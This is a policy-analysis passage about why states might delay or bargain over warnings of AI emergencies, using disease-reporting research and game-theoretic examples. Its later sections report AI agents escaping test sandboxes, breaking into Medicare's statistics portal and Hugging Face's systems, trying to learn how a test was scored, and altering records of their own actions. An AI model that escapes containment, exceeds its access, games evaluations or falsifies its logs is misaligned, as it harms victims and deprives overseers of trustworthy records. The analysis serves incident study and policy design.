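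The fund could reverse the incentive by paying for harm avoided, which falls with each day of delay, or by cutting the payment for each day the state has known about the emergency, as some whistleblower programmes do for late reports. Either rule would have to rely on the day the state first knew, a date that the state itself controls.

### Rules that demand proof

A fund that paid for genuine alerts would have to set a deadline for proof. If the proof must come with the alert, a state that reports a strong suspicion on day 0 earns nothing, while a state that spends four days collecting logs before it reports earns the full amount.

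Even if proof is due later, a state might delay its warning to avoid the embarrassment of a false alarm. Suppose that on day 0 the reporting state thinks there is a one in two chance that the agents have escaped, and that it will know on day 2. A genuine warning brings a reward of 60 and losses of 20, while a false alarm brings embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 30. Warning on day 0 has an expected gain of 5, which is half of 40 minus half of 30. Waiting until day 2 has an expected gain of 20, because the state then warns only if the escape is real. If the receiving states agreed never to blame anyone for an honest false alarm, both choices would have an expected gain of 20, and even a small deduction for lateness would make the early warning better.

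Disease reporting has a similar requirement. According to *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, the World Health Organization (WHO) generally needs laboratory confirmation and the consent of the national authorities before it verifies an outbreak, and either can delay the announcement. In *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its detection was 29 days. Confirming the disease took a median of 23 days after detection, and declaring the outbreak took 30. These medians come from few outbreaks (16 for the time to detection), but they suggest that the steps between detecting an outbreak and declaring it can take as long as detecting it, even in countries where nobody was bargaining over a reward.

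### Hope of better terms

The reporting state might also wait because it thinks its position will improve over the next few days. Suppose the agents have entered hospitals in one country and may reach a second by day 3. If they do, the warning will be worth 70 to each country on that day, or 140 in all, and an equal split between the reporting state and the two countries together gives a price of 80. If they do not, the price will be 45. A state that calls on day 0 gets 60, so waiting brings a higher expected price if the chance of spread is above about 43 percent.

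At a 50 percent chance, the state gains 2.5 on average by waiting, while the warning's value to the first country alone falls by 30. An approaching summit, or an election that might bring in a more generous government, could have the same effect. Two governments can also both be too optimistic, each believing that the other will give way tomorrow.

A reward agreed in advance removes this kind of hope if the sum cannot change during the emergency. In the example, a price of 60 on every day would make the state indifferent between calling on day 0 and day 3, so the agreement would also need a deduction for lateness.

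### Silence to avoid punishment

States have concealed emergencies even when no reward was at stake, because other countries punish those that report them. When Peru reported an outbreak of cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. The country lost 790 million dollars in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost in health care and lost work.

Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, used a game-theoretic model to study how medical assistance and trade sanctions affect a country's decisions to look for outbreaks and report them. In the model, sanctions that trading partners impose out of fear, before an outbreak is confirmed, can encourage reporting because a country already losing trade over rumours gives up less by admitting the truth. Medical assistance also encourages reporting.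 *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined both incentives in African reports of meningitis.

Governments impose these penalties even when experts advise against them. During the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, the WHO advised against trade and travel restrictions because it thought they would not stop the disease, but 47 states imposed them anyway. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that governments use these barriers as political cover to avoid losing support at home. This political incentive makes any promise of leniency hard to believe. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that states have reasons to conceal outbreaks because other states cannot credibly commit to avoiding excessive measures once the news is out.

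South Africa's case in November 2021 shows how quickly a country can be penalised for a warning. Its scientists identified a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and the country reported it to the WHO on 24 November, 15 days after the earliest sample then known to contain it was collected. The next day the United Kingdom announced that it would suspend flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries, and the European Union and the United States followed within days. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants, and the Netherlands later found the variant in samples taken before the bans. Because South Africa reported quickly, its case is not evidence that penalties cause delay. But it does show the next government in the same position that a prompt warning can lead to heavy losses, since no reward for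 the warning came close to covering the loss of a summer tourist season.

*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) tested whether such fears slow reporting in general. Governments might report late because they lack laboratories and staff, or because they do not want to report. Using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, Worsnop found evidence that unwillingness, and not just inability, causes delay. The study therefore recommends that governments reduce the economic and political harm that comes from reporting, as well as pay for better surveillance. This supports the view that penalties matter, but the unwilling states could also include one that delayed its report to get more aid.

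Other studies give more weight to capacity and to changes in the rules. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* measured the time gap between reports on ProMED-mail, an informal email network for outbreak news, and official WHO reports. It found that the gap narrowed with the adoption of the revised International Health Regulations in 2005 and was associated with civil liberties and human development. This measure has an advantage here because a government can hardly claim not to have heard of an outbreak that has appeared on a public mailing list.

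Fear of punishment also discourages reporting inside countries. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, 56 field epidemiologists rated possible obstacles to reporting. They rated fear of economic damage almost the same as poor coordination between agencies and staff who lacked the authority to report. One described a tourist town where officials did not want to declare a cholera outbreak. An AI company that finds its agents in a foreign network is in the same position as the town. Its government may be ready to warn other countries, but it can do so only if the company tells it.

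### What changed when the WHO could publish without consent

If states stay silent to avoid penalties, they should speak sooner when silence no longer protects them. The WHO's experience with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is one test of this. On 27 November 2002, its monitoring network picked up signs of a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. According to Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, the Chinese government dismissed the WHO's first formal request for information, and the WHO sent a second on 10 February 2003. The next day, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, the health ministry in Beijing reported 300 cases and 5 deaths. China later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November. SARS infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries.

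Under the rules of the time, the WHO could not alert its members to an outbreak without the consent of the country concerned. The revised regulations, approved in 2005 and in effect since 2007, allow the WHO to share information from other sources if the country does not cooperate and the risk is large enough.

Ge's model of this change has three actors: a government with an outbreak, the WHO, and a group of powerful countries that can send aid or close their borders. A severe outbreak does damage of 1 at home. Aid reduces the damage, and border restrictions add a cost. The amounts depend on how closely the powerful countries are tied to the one with the outbreak, a quantity α between 0 (isolated) and 1 (fully integrated). Once the powerful countries are sure that the outbreak is severe, they choose

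aid = (1 + α)/γ and restrictions = (1 − α)/λ,

where γ and λ measure how expensive each response is for them. Ge assumes that aid is the more expensive.

When γ = 6 and λ = 2, a well-connected country with α = 0.8 receives aid of 0.3 and suffers restrictions of 0.1. Reporting lowers its total loss from 1 to 0.8, so it reports willingly. An isolated country with α = 0.2 receives aid of 0.2 and suffers restrictions of 0.4. Reporting would raise its loss from 1 to 1.2, so it would rather conceal the outbreak. The WHO wants the disease contained, and both aid and restrictions help, but publishing against a government's wishes harms it politically. If that harm is below 0.6, the sum of the aid and restrictions for the isolated country, the WHO will publish. The isolated country would then lose 1.2 even if it stayed silent, and a little reputation for having lied, so it reports first.

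In this model, a reward speeds up a warning. The well-connected country gives its warning at once because it expects help, which follows automatically from the news. Nobody bargains over the help, and the country cannot increase it by delaying.

To test the model, Ge collected 2,874 of the WHO's Disease Outbreak News reports and counted them for 151 countries in each year from 1996 to 2019. Ge measured a country's isolation by how far its votes at the UN General Assembly were from those of the United States. After the reform, reports from isolated countries rose relative to those from others. In the version of the analysis that allows each country its own curved trend over time, one extra unit of distance was associated with a rise of about 38 percent in the number of reports plus one, the quantity Ge analysed. The rise was larger for diseases that worry travellers than for those that vaccines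 prevent, as expected if border restrictions were the motive. Distance from China or Russia was not associated with a similar rise.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Without separate trends for each country, the rise is about 8 percent. When Ge fixed each country's isolation at its average before the reform, one estimate without those trends was not statistically significant. In an earlier version in *Empowered by Information*, Ge (2022) also reported that countries poorly aligned with the United States had sent fewer reports before the reform, as one would expect from concealment.

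Ge counted reports, and a count does not show how late each one came. After 2005 the WHO could also publish without a government's confirmation, which might raise the count without making any government more willing to report. The result held when Ge removed the reports that gave no sign of government cooperation.

The finding fits the explanation that states delay to avoid penalties, but it does not rule out that they delay to seek rewards. A state that expects someone else to publish the news cannot trade it for a reward either, so an organisation's power to publish shortens both kinds of delay. No organisation has a comparable power over AI emergencies or a similar network for detecting them. The closest equivalents are the victims of an attack and private investigators like those who reported the agents linked to Tencent. A government would delay less if it expected them to find the evidence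 within days.

### Eighty-three days without a reward: the Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows how long a warning about AI can take when nobody has offered a reward for it. An OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending when it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It read public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review found no access to patient records.

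Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent entered the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws.

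Evidence at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October agrees with these dates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned in August of the 18 June access and notified the government on 10 September. The access and the notification left traces on Australian computers, but the August date depends on OpenAI's own account, which Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) also relayed in September.

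| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | up to 54 |
| From the record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| From the email until the agency confirmed the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

As far as the records show, slow detection accounts for about two thirds of the 83 days before the email. A reward cannot explain the other 29 days, because nobody had promised OpenAI anything for speaking. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests that OpenAI waited until it had a fuller account, as a state might under a rule that demanded proof. But Kwon was apologising to politicians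 who were considering tighter regulation, and this explanation reflects better on OpenAI than fear of publicity would. The tabled documents hint at the company's own standard. In mid-September a ministerial aide cited news reports that OpenAI would make incidents needing minor investigation public within 12 business days. Counted from 12 August, that limit would have expired on 28 August.

The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so the side receiving the warning also had reasons to keep the matter quiet for a time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports his complaint that the company had taken far too long.

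The case gives only a rough baseline for delays without a reward. It involves a company and a foreign agency, with no sign that the American government passed on the message. The incident was also minor, and a company might move faster if hospitals were failing. Still, if a government took 29 days to report an emergency under a reward scheme, nobody could blame the reward for the whole delay, since OpenAI took at least as long without one.

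### How to tell the causes apart

Slow detection is the easiest cause of delay to identify, because it ends on the day the state learns of the emergency. Identifying it requires a dated internal record, such as OpenAI's log entry of 12 August. During any delay after that date, the state or company knew of the emergency but gave no warning.

After that date, a state may stay silent because it fears penalties or because it hopes for a reward, and a promise of immunity would end only the silence that comes from fear. The timing of the warning is also a clue. A state that fears punishment will speak when others are about to find out, and extra money will matter only if it covers the penalty. A state that is waiting for a better reward will speak when the two sides agree on terms or when the reward stops growing. A request for payment that reached the receiving states before the alert would suggest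 that the state was waiting for a reward, and an internal memo about sanctions would suggest that it feared a penalty.

Governments can also have several motives at once and seldom write them down, so a comparison over time would be more reliable. Suppose several countries agreed to pay for warnings but left the amount open until each emergency. If rewards cause delay, the time between a state learning of an emergency and warning others should lengthen after the agreement starts. It should lengthen most for emergencies that do no damage in the reporting state, since waiting harms that state least. If penalties are the main cause, the payments should have little effect or should shorten the delay by offsetting part of the loss. Researchers could check whether something else had changed, such as the quality of monitoring, by looking at emergencies that earn no payment in the same countries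 and years.

This comparison requires dates from before and after the scheme began, and few exist for AI emergencies. Companies would have to record when they first noticed each incident and give those records to someone other than their own government. A state that had delayed its warning to get a larger reward would have the strongest reason to withhold the records or change the dates.

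## When a warning is bundled with other demands

A reporting state can also bundle a warning with other demands, making it depend on concessions in another field, such as chip exports, sanctions or market access. Suppose a government finds that AI agents from one of its laboratories have entered a foreign power grid. It might offer to explain what they did there if the other country first lifts a ban on selling it advanced chips. This differs from asking for a reward because the concession belongs to an older dispute, in which the receiving state has its own reasons to refuse. The distinction is not sharp, since a few hundred chips could serve as a simple payment, but a change in export policy would affect the receiving state long after the emergency.

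### Why governments link issues

In issue linkage, one side makes agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known linkage proposals seemed to come from countries trying to extend their power in one field into others. President Richard Nixon, for example, got Japan to accept limits on its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied.

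Tollison and Willett were more interested in another motive, taken from the economics of exchange. Two countries that trade concessions across issues may complete more deals that benefit both. The political scientist Christina Davis later found this in American farm-trade talks with Japan and Europe. Japan and Europe opened their markets further when negotiators tied agriculture to industrial goods, because industrial exporters then lobbied for the whole package. According to Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2004), Tollison and Willett and the negotiation scholar James Sebenius recommended linkage for fields such as security and finance, but stressed that it raises transaction costs, the time and effort of negotiating.

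A variation on the worked example shows how a link can help. As before, a warning on day 0 saves the receiving state 100 and costs the reporting state 20, but the receiving state's legislature now refuses to pay money to a rival. The reporting state wants licences to buy chips. The licences are worth 50 to it and would cost the receiving state 30, because the receiving state would lose part of its technological lead.

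| Agreement | Reporting state | Receiving state |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | −20 | +100 |
| Chip licences alone | +50 | −30 |
| Both together | +30 | +70 |

Either agreement alone leaves one side worse off, so that side refuses it. The package benefits both sides because the licences replace the money that the legislature will not pay.

### How a link can block a warning

Now suppose that the agents have also damaged the reporting state's own networks. It needs foreign help to remove the agents, so it would gain 10 by warning even if it got nothing else. Suppose also that it demands much more advanced chips, which are still worth 50 to it, but the receiving state would lose 120 by licensing them. Without the demand, the reporting state warns and gains 10, while the receiving state gains 100. With the demand, the receiving state would lose 20 overall by accepting, so it refuses. If the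 reporting state insists, neither side gets the benefit of a warning.

The reporting state might still make the demand because it does not know how much the receiving state would lose by agreeing to the licences. Suppose it thinks losses of 30 and 120 are equally likely. Insisting on the package then gives the reporting state 60 half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 30, compared with a certain 10 without the demand. But the two states together can expect only 65 with the demand and 110 without it. The reporting state would gain on average by insisting as long as it saw more than a one in six chance of success.

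The warning state could drop the demand after a refusal, but the warning loses 10 in value every day. If the receiving state expects the warning state to give up on day 2, it will refuse even when the licences would cost it only 30, because a free warning on day 2 is worth 80 and accepting the demand now would leave it with 70.

Governments sometimes rescue an agreement by separating it from other issues. Shattuck (2026), in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, gives the example of Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who in the late 1980s separated a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles from a broader arms control package.

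### Time, ministries and precedent

Even a link that benefits both sides can lose its value while they negotiate. In the first example, the receiving state gains 70 from the package if the two sides agree on day 0, 20 if the talks last five days, and nothing if they last seven.

A demand about chips would probably lengthen the talks, because it brings in people who have no role in an alert. One official can send an alert by telephone, but export licences involve trade and security departments, chip companies and sometimes the legislature. In Washington these groups disagreed about chips even without an emergency, and in an emergency the departments would have a few hours to settle the question. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the Treasury and State Departments had both helped to draft new restrictions on China, and that Chinese officials blamed the restrictions on divisions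 within the administration.

If Beijing obtained chip licences in exchange for a warning, other governments with warnings to give would also have reason to ask for something similar. Washington, for example, could demand that China loosen its export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Each emergency could then reopen the two countries' other disputes.

The best argument for linkage is that a late warning is better than none. On day 5 of the first example, the package leaves the reporting state better off by 30 and the receiving state by 20, while neither would gain under a ban on linking. As with a cash reward, this argument holds only if the reporting state would otherwise have stayed silent. A state that wants help, or fears that others will find out anyway, would have warned without the concession.

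### Chip controls and the alert talks of 2026

The United States proposed a channel for AI incidents on 20 September 2026. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and on the equipment for making them. Stanciuc describes these controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. In The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*, Bessent said the United States wanted "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

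The Chinese side said less. Its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, mentioned AI but not the American proposal. As Stanciuc relays them, neither statement included a demand for chips in return.

Four days later Trump and Xi agreed to the channel. This fits the second numerical example, in which the sides agree because nobody adds a demand that one of them would refuse. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, offered a similar explanation in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. He said that a notification system required the two countries only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

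The separation was incomplete, however, because the two governments discussed AI and trade in the same series of meetings. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman saying that the first AI dialogue took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The same round covered tariff cuts and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also called the AI dialogue "integral" to a stable relationship between the two countries based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. If Beijing thought Washington was treating it disrespectfully, it could cite those words to justify suspending the dialogue.

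In November, days before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Both sides still promised greater cooperation on AI. Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that Washington was still licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. The promise to cooperate was easy to make, however, and neither government has had to send a warning that would hurt its own interests while the other was restricting something it badly wanted.

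### The military talks that China cancelled in 2022

China has cut contacts with the United States over an unrelated dispute before. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China, which claims the island as its territory, responded with military exercises and eight measures, listed in its foreign ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three military contacts: a talk between regional commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change.

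Shattuck found that none of the three military contacts took place in 2022 or 2023, and that they returned only after President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023. The two countries' top generals spoke by video on 21 December, and the defence policy talks resumed on 8 January 2024, according to Kuramitsu (2024), in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*. That was 17 months after the cancellation, and the regional commanders did not speak until September 2024, after 25 months.

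Some contact continued. Inquirer's *The China-US military chill* (2023), a Reuters report, found that military attachés at the two embassies could still meet officials and that ships and aircraft still talked to each other by radio. The ministry's list did not mention the telephone line between the two defence ministries, but the Chinese military refused calls on it from the US defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cited the Pentagon's annual report on China. A general dislike of hotlines is an unlikely reason for the refusals, because China opened a defence hotline with Japan during the same period, as the United States Institute of Peace's *Three Takeaways on U.S.-China Relations After the Shangri-La Summit* noted.

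China's cancellation of military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan may have been meant to deter later visits as well as to protest hers. It looks at first like protest rather than bundling, because the Defense Ministry named no concession that would restore the talks and Washington could not undo a visit that was already over. Jiang (2022), in *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*, quotes a ministry spokesman who called the measures a "necessary warning". Chinese policymakers and analysts told Scobell, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, that the military exercises had kept the next speaker, Kevin McCarthy, from visiting the island.

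By mid-2023 China was bundling the resumption of talks with other demands. Chinese officials wanted Washington to drop the sanctions it had imposed in 2018 on Li Shangfu, who had since become defence minister. Li and others also asked for fewer American patrols near China's coast and an end to arms sales to Taiwan. One foreign ministry official told Reuters that the United States had to remove the sanctions first. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the region, said candid talks should not be "used as a bargaining chip". The bundling did not work, since China removed Li from office in October 2023 and the talks resumed without the concessions on patrols and arms sales.

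The distinction matters because the other government can accept or refuse a demand, but it cannot buy an end to a protest with no demand attached. In 2022 the United States could do little except wait. If an AI emergency had begun in China during those months, a prior agreement to pay for warnings might not have helped, because a government that refuses calls in order to show anger may value the gesture more than the money.

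Shattuck thinks that this could happen to the AI dialogue if an American politician acted in support of Taiwan, and urges both governments to separate such contacts from their other disputes. The Chinese interviewees in the study by Scobell and colleagues suggest that separating them would be difficult. They said that China rejects the American practice of cooperating in some fields while competing in others, and that it will stop cooperating in other fields when Washington threatens its core interests. The interviewees included policymakers, but they spoke about Taiwan, and nobody asked them whether China would withhold a warning about a danger to civilians.

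### Free alerts and negotiated help

One possible rule would forbid states to tie an alert to other demands, but let them attach demands to the help that follows, such as sending engineers or answering questions for several weeks. An alert takes little effort to give and loses value faster, while a state that sends help has a better claim to something in return.

In the example, suppose the alert alone accounts for 60 of the 100 that a warning saves, and later help for the other 40. If five days of bargaining delay the whole warning, the receiving state loses 50. If the alert arrives on day 0 and bargaining delays only the help, the state loses 20.

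The rule is less attractive to the reporting state. Selling the whole warning on day 0 for 60 would gain it 40. If it instead gave the alert away at a cost of 5 and then sold the help, which costs it 15 to provide, an equal split of the remaining gain would bring it 12.5, or 7.5 after the cost of the alert. If bargaining over the help took five days, it would end up 2.5 worse off than if it had said nothing. It therefore needs another reason to send the alert, such as a treaty duty or, for the United States and China, the expectation of free alerts in return.

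The events of 2022 and 2023 give the rule some support, because ship and aircraft crews kept talking while senior officials did not. An alert system run by technical staff might likewise survive a political quarrel. But the refused telephone calls show that a line can exist without anyone being willing to answer it. The two militaries began working on a remedy when a new working group on crisis communication first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. They plan a memorandum on the subject, and it would help if each side promised in it to keep answering during disputes, but the Pentagon has given no details of what they have agreed.

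The rule works worst when one side controls what the other most wants. If an emergency began in China, a warning might be Beijing's only leverage over Washington on chips. The rule would require Beijing to share the warning without asking for anything in return, while Washington would remain free to set the terms of any later exchange. Beijing would have the most reason to break the rule when Washington most needed Beijing to follow it. If the emergency began in the United States, Washington would control both the warning and the chips, and the rule would protect China.

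A ban on linking warnings to other issues would not stop either side from doing it silently. Washington could approve chip licences faster for a government that had been quick to warn, and Beijing could leave a call unanswered after new export controls. Neither would have to state a demand, so the other side could not prove a violation.

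## When the alert comes without the logs or the model

If states had to send alerts for free, the technical detail would be the main thing left to bargain over. In the previous example, the detail and the help that follows are worth 40 to the receiving states and cost 15 to provide, so an equal split of the gain gives a price of 27.5.

The alert also creates demand for the details it leaves out. Suppose a hospital disconnects its machines after a brief message that AI agents have entered its network. It then loses money, and may endanger patients, every day until its engineers know which machines the agents reached. The reporting state can use this to ask for a larger reward for the details, while truthfully saying that it sent its warning on day 0.

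A state that withholds files may be protecting sensitive information. Logs can contain patients' records, and a model's weights could let a criminal run the dangerous system. How suspicious a refusal looks depends on which files the state withholds.

### What receiving states could do with each kind of file

| Kind of detail | Use to receiving states | How they could check it | Harm its release could do |
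|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the event | Deciding how seriously to respond and where to look | Only against their own records | Embarrassment, but few lost secrets |
| Logs of what the agents did on computers | Finding affected machines and replacing stolen passwords | By comparing them with the victims' logs | Exposes private data and security flaws |
| Transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions | Learning what the agents wanted and whether some are still active | Actions against logs, but reasoning has no outside check | Shows rivals how the model works and criminals how it attacked |
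| Results of tests of dangerous abilities | Judging what the system could do next | By repeating the tests, which requires the model | Shows rivals how advanced the model is |
| Weights | Running the system to test defences and look for causes | By running them and comparing the behaviour with the transcripts | Spreads a dangerous system that nobody can recall |

Logs help most in the first hours, and a short extract, such as a list of stolen passwords, reveals almost nothing about the model. Weights are the most dangerous to release and help least at the start, because a hospital's engineers can clean their network without running the model. Most governments in the same position would refuse to hand over weights, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for refusing to share the password list.

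### Why silence about the files should look bad

Economic theory gives one reason to expect that states would share much of this without payment. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it. Buyers suspect that a seller who offers no proof has a bad product, so the seller with the best product proves its quality. That makes the remaining silent sellers look worse, so the next best seller does the same. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller is silent.

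Suppose logs show how serious an escape of AI agents was on a scale from 1 to 4, and each grade is equally likely. The receiving states impose penalties worth 10 per grade. If they cannot see a state's logs, they assume the average grade of the states that withhold theirs.

| Grades whose logs come out | Average grade of the silent states | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 |
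| 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 40 |

If no state shows its logs, a silent state pays 25, so a state with a grade 1 escape shows its logs and pays 10. A silent state then pays 30, so a state with a grade 2 escape shows its logs and pays 20. A state with a grade 3 escape then shows its logs for the same reason. Only a state with a grade 4 escape stays silent, so everyone knows that silence means grade 4.

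This reasoning is strongest for a state that only wants to look innocent. A state that also wants to sell its logs wants others to think the escape was serious, because that makes the logs worth more. Its silence could mean either that the escape was terrible or that the logs contain nothing worth buying. A state could also prove an escape's grade without sharing the files engineers need, for example by showing an auditor enough pages to prove that the escape was mild while keeping the password list.

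### When silence reveals little

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye instead assumed that investors do not know whether a company's manager has any information to disclose. A manager who is hiding bad news then looks the same as one who has nothing to report.

Suppose half of all reporting states have no usable logs because the companies did not keep them, and the receiving states cannot tell which ones. States with logs of a grade 1 or 2 escape still show them. The states that show no logs are then those that have none and those hiding grade 3 or 4 escapes, and the average grade among them is about 2.8. Each of these states pays 28. The hiding states would pay 30 or 40 if they showed their logs, so they gain by hiding them. The states without logs pay about 3 more than they would if nobody hid anything.

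If the receiving states were 90 percent sure that logs existed, only states with a grade 4 escape would still hide them. A rule that made companies keep logs would therefore lead states to disclose more information, even if it gave no foreign government a right to see the logs.

African reports of meningitis show a similar pattern. In 1988 Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination of pilgrims to Mecca, which gave countries a reason not to admit outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues estimated that an additional 5 percent of the 54 countries they studied stopped reporting cases each year. Reports fell sharply among countries outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries prone to epidemics, and much less among those inside it. They argue that nobody would have believed a country with a long history of epidemics if it suddenly reported none. The evidence for the overall decline is weaker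 when they use measles reports as a comparison, and the estimate falls to 3.4 percent.

A state may also withhold its logs to protect trade secrets. Suppose showing them would reveal secrets worth 25. Even a state with a grade 1 escape would lose 35 by showing its logs and only 25 by staying silent, so every state stays silent and the receiving states learn nothing. If the secrets were worth less than 5, states would still show the logs for every grade except the worst.

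Unravelling also fails if states can alter their logs without leaving a trace, because they would then always present a grade 1 escape. The receiving states would ignore all logs and go back to assuming the average.

### What came out after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No state was involved in the warning and nobody offered a reward, but the incident shows how much detail a company will publish when outsiders know it has the records.

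The victim, Hugging Face, gave the first public alert in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and said that it did not know which AI model was behind it. It had its own log of more than 17,000 events, but the safety filters of leading commercial models blocked its attempts to analyse the log because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It instead used an openly released model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials (passwords and access keys) inside its own systems. It reconstructed the timeline before it knew whose agents were responsible, which suggests that a victim with good logs has less to fear from a state that withholds its logs.

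On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were running on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. The report came out on 26 August, 37 days after the company identified its agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a joint analysis the same day. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the exact prompt given to the agents and included no code. Hugging Face's post-mortem, published in late July, was a few pages shorter but contained code and evidence from its systems.

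Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the joint METR and Redwood analysis. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. In all, they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model, which had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

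| Publisher | When | Basis | What readers still could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Alert on 16 July, post-mortem in late July | Its own logs | In the alert, whose model was responsible |
| OpenAI | First statement on 21 July, technical report on 26 August | Its own records | The exact prompt, code and the agents' actual messages |
| Wijk and colleagues | Joint report on 26 August | Transcripts, the agents' messages and interviews at OpenAI | The main model, its training and events after 13 July |

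In its first statement about the attack, OpenAI said the agents were trying to get the solutions to their test from Hugging Face's database. After reading the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did, but the evidence of their motives was in OpenAI's files. An early summary from a reporting state could be wrong in the same way, even if the state was honest.

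The records also contained false entries, because the agents had experimented with changing the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7 percent, showed clear signs of this. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler ones. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although some of the agents in the attack had been running on that model, and they warned that its summaries might be mistaken or deliberately misleading. In an AI emergency, receiving states would have to consider that the AI system, as well as the government that sent the evidence, might have altered it.

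OpenAI's disclosures fit the theory of unravelling fairly well. After 21 July, everyone knew that the company had logs and transcripts. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve them. Complete silence would have looked terrible. The August report even included embarrassing facts, for example that a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the test environment on 27 June and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. But OpenAI might have disclosed this much because it feared the courts, or because it wanted other companies to learn from the incident.

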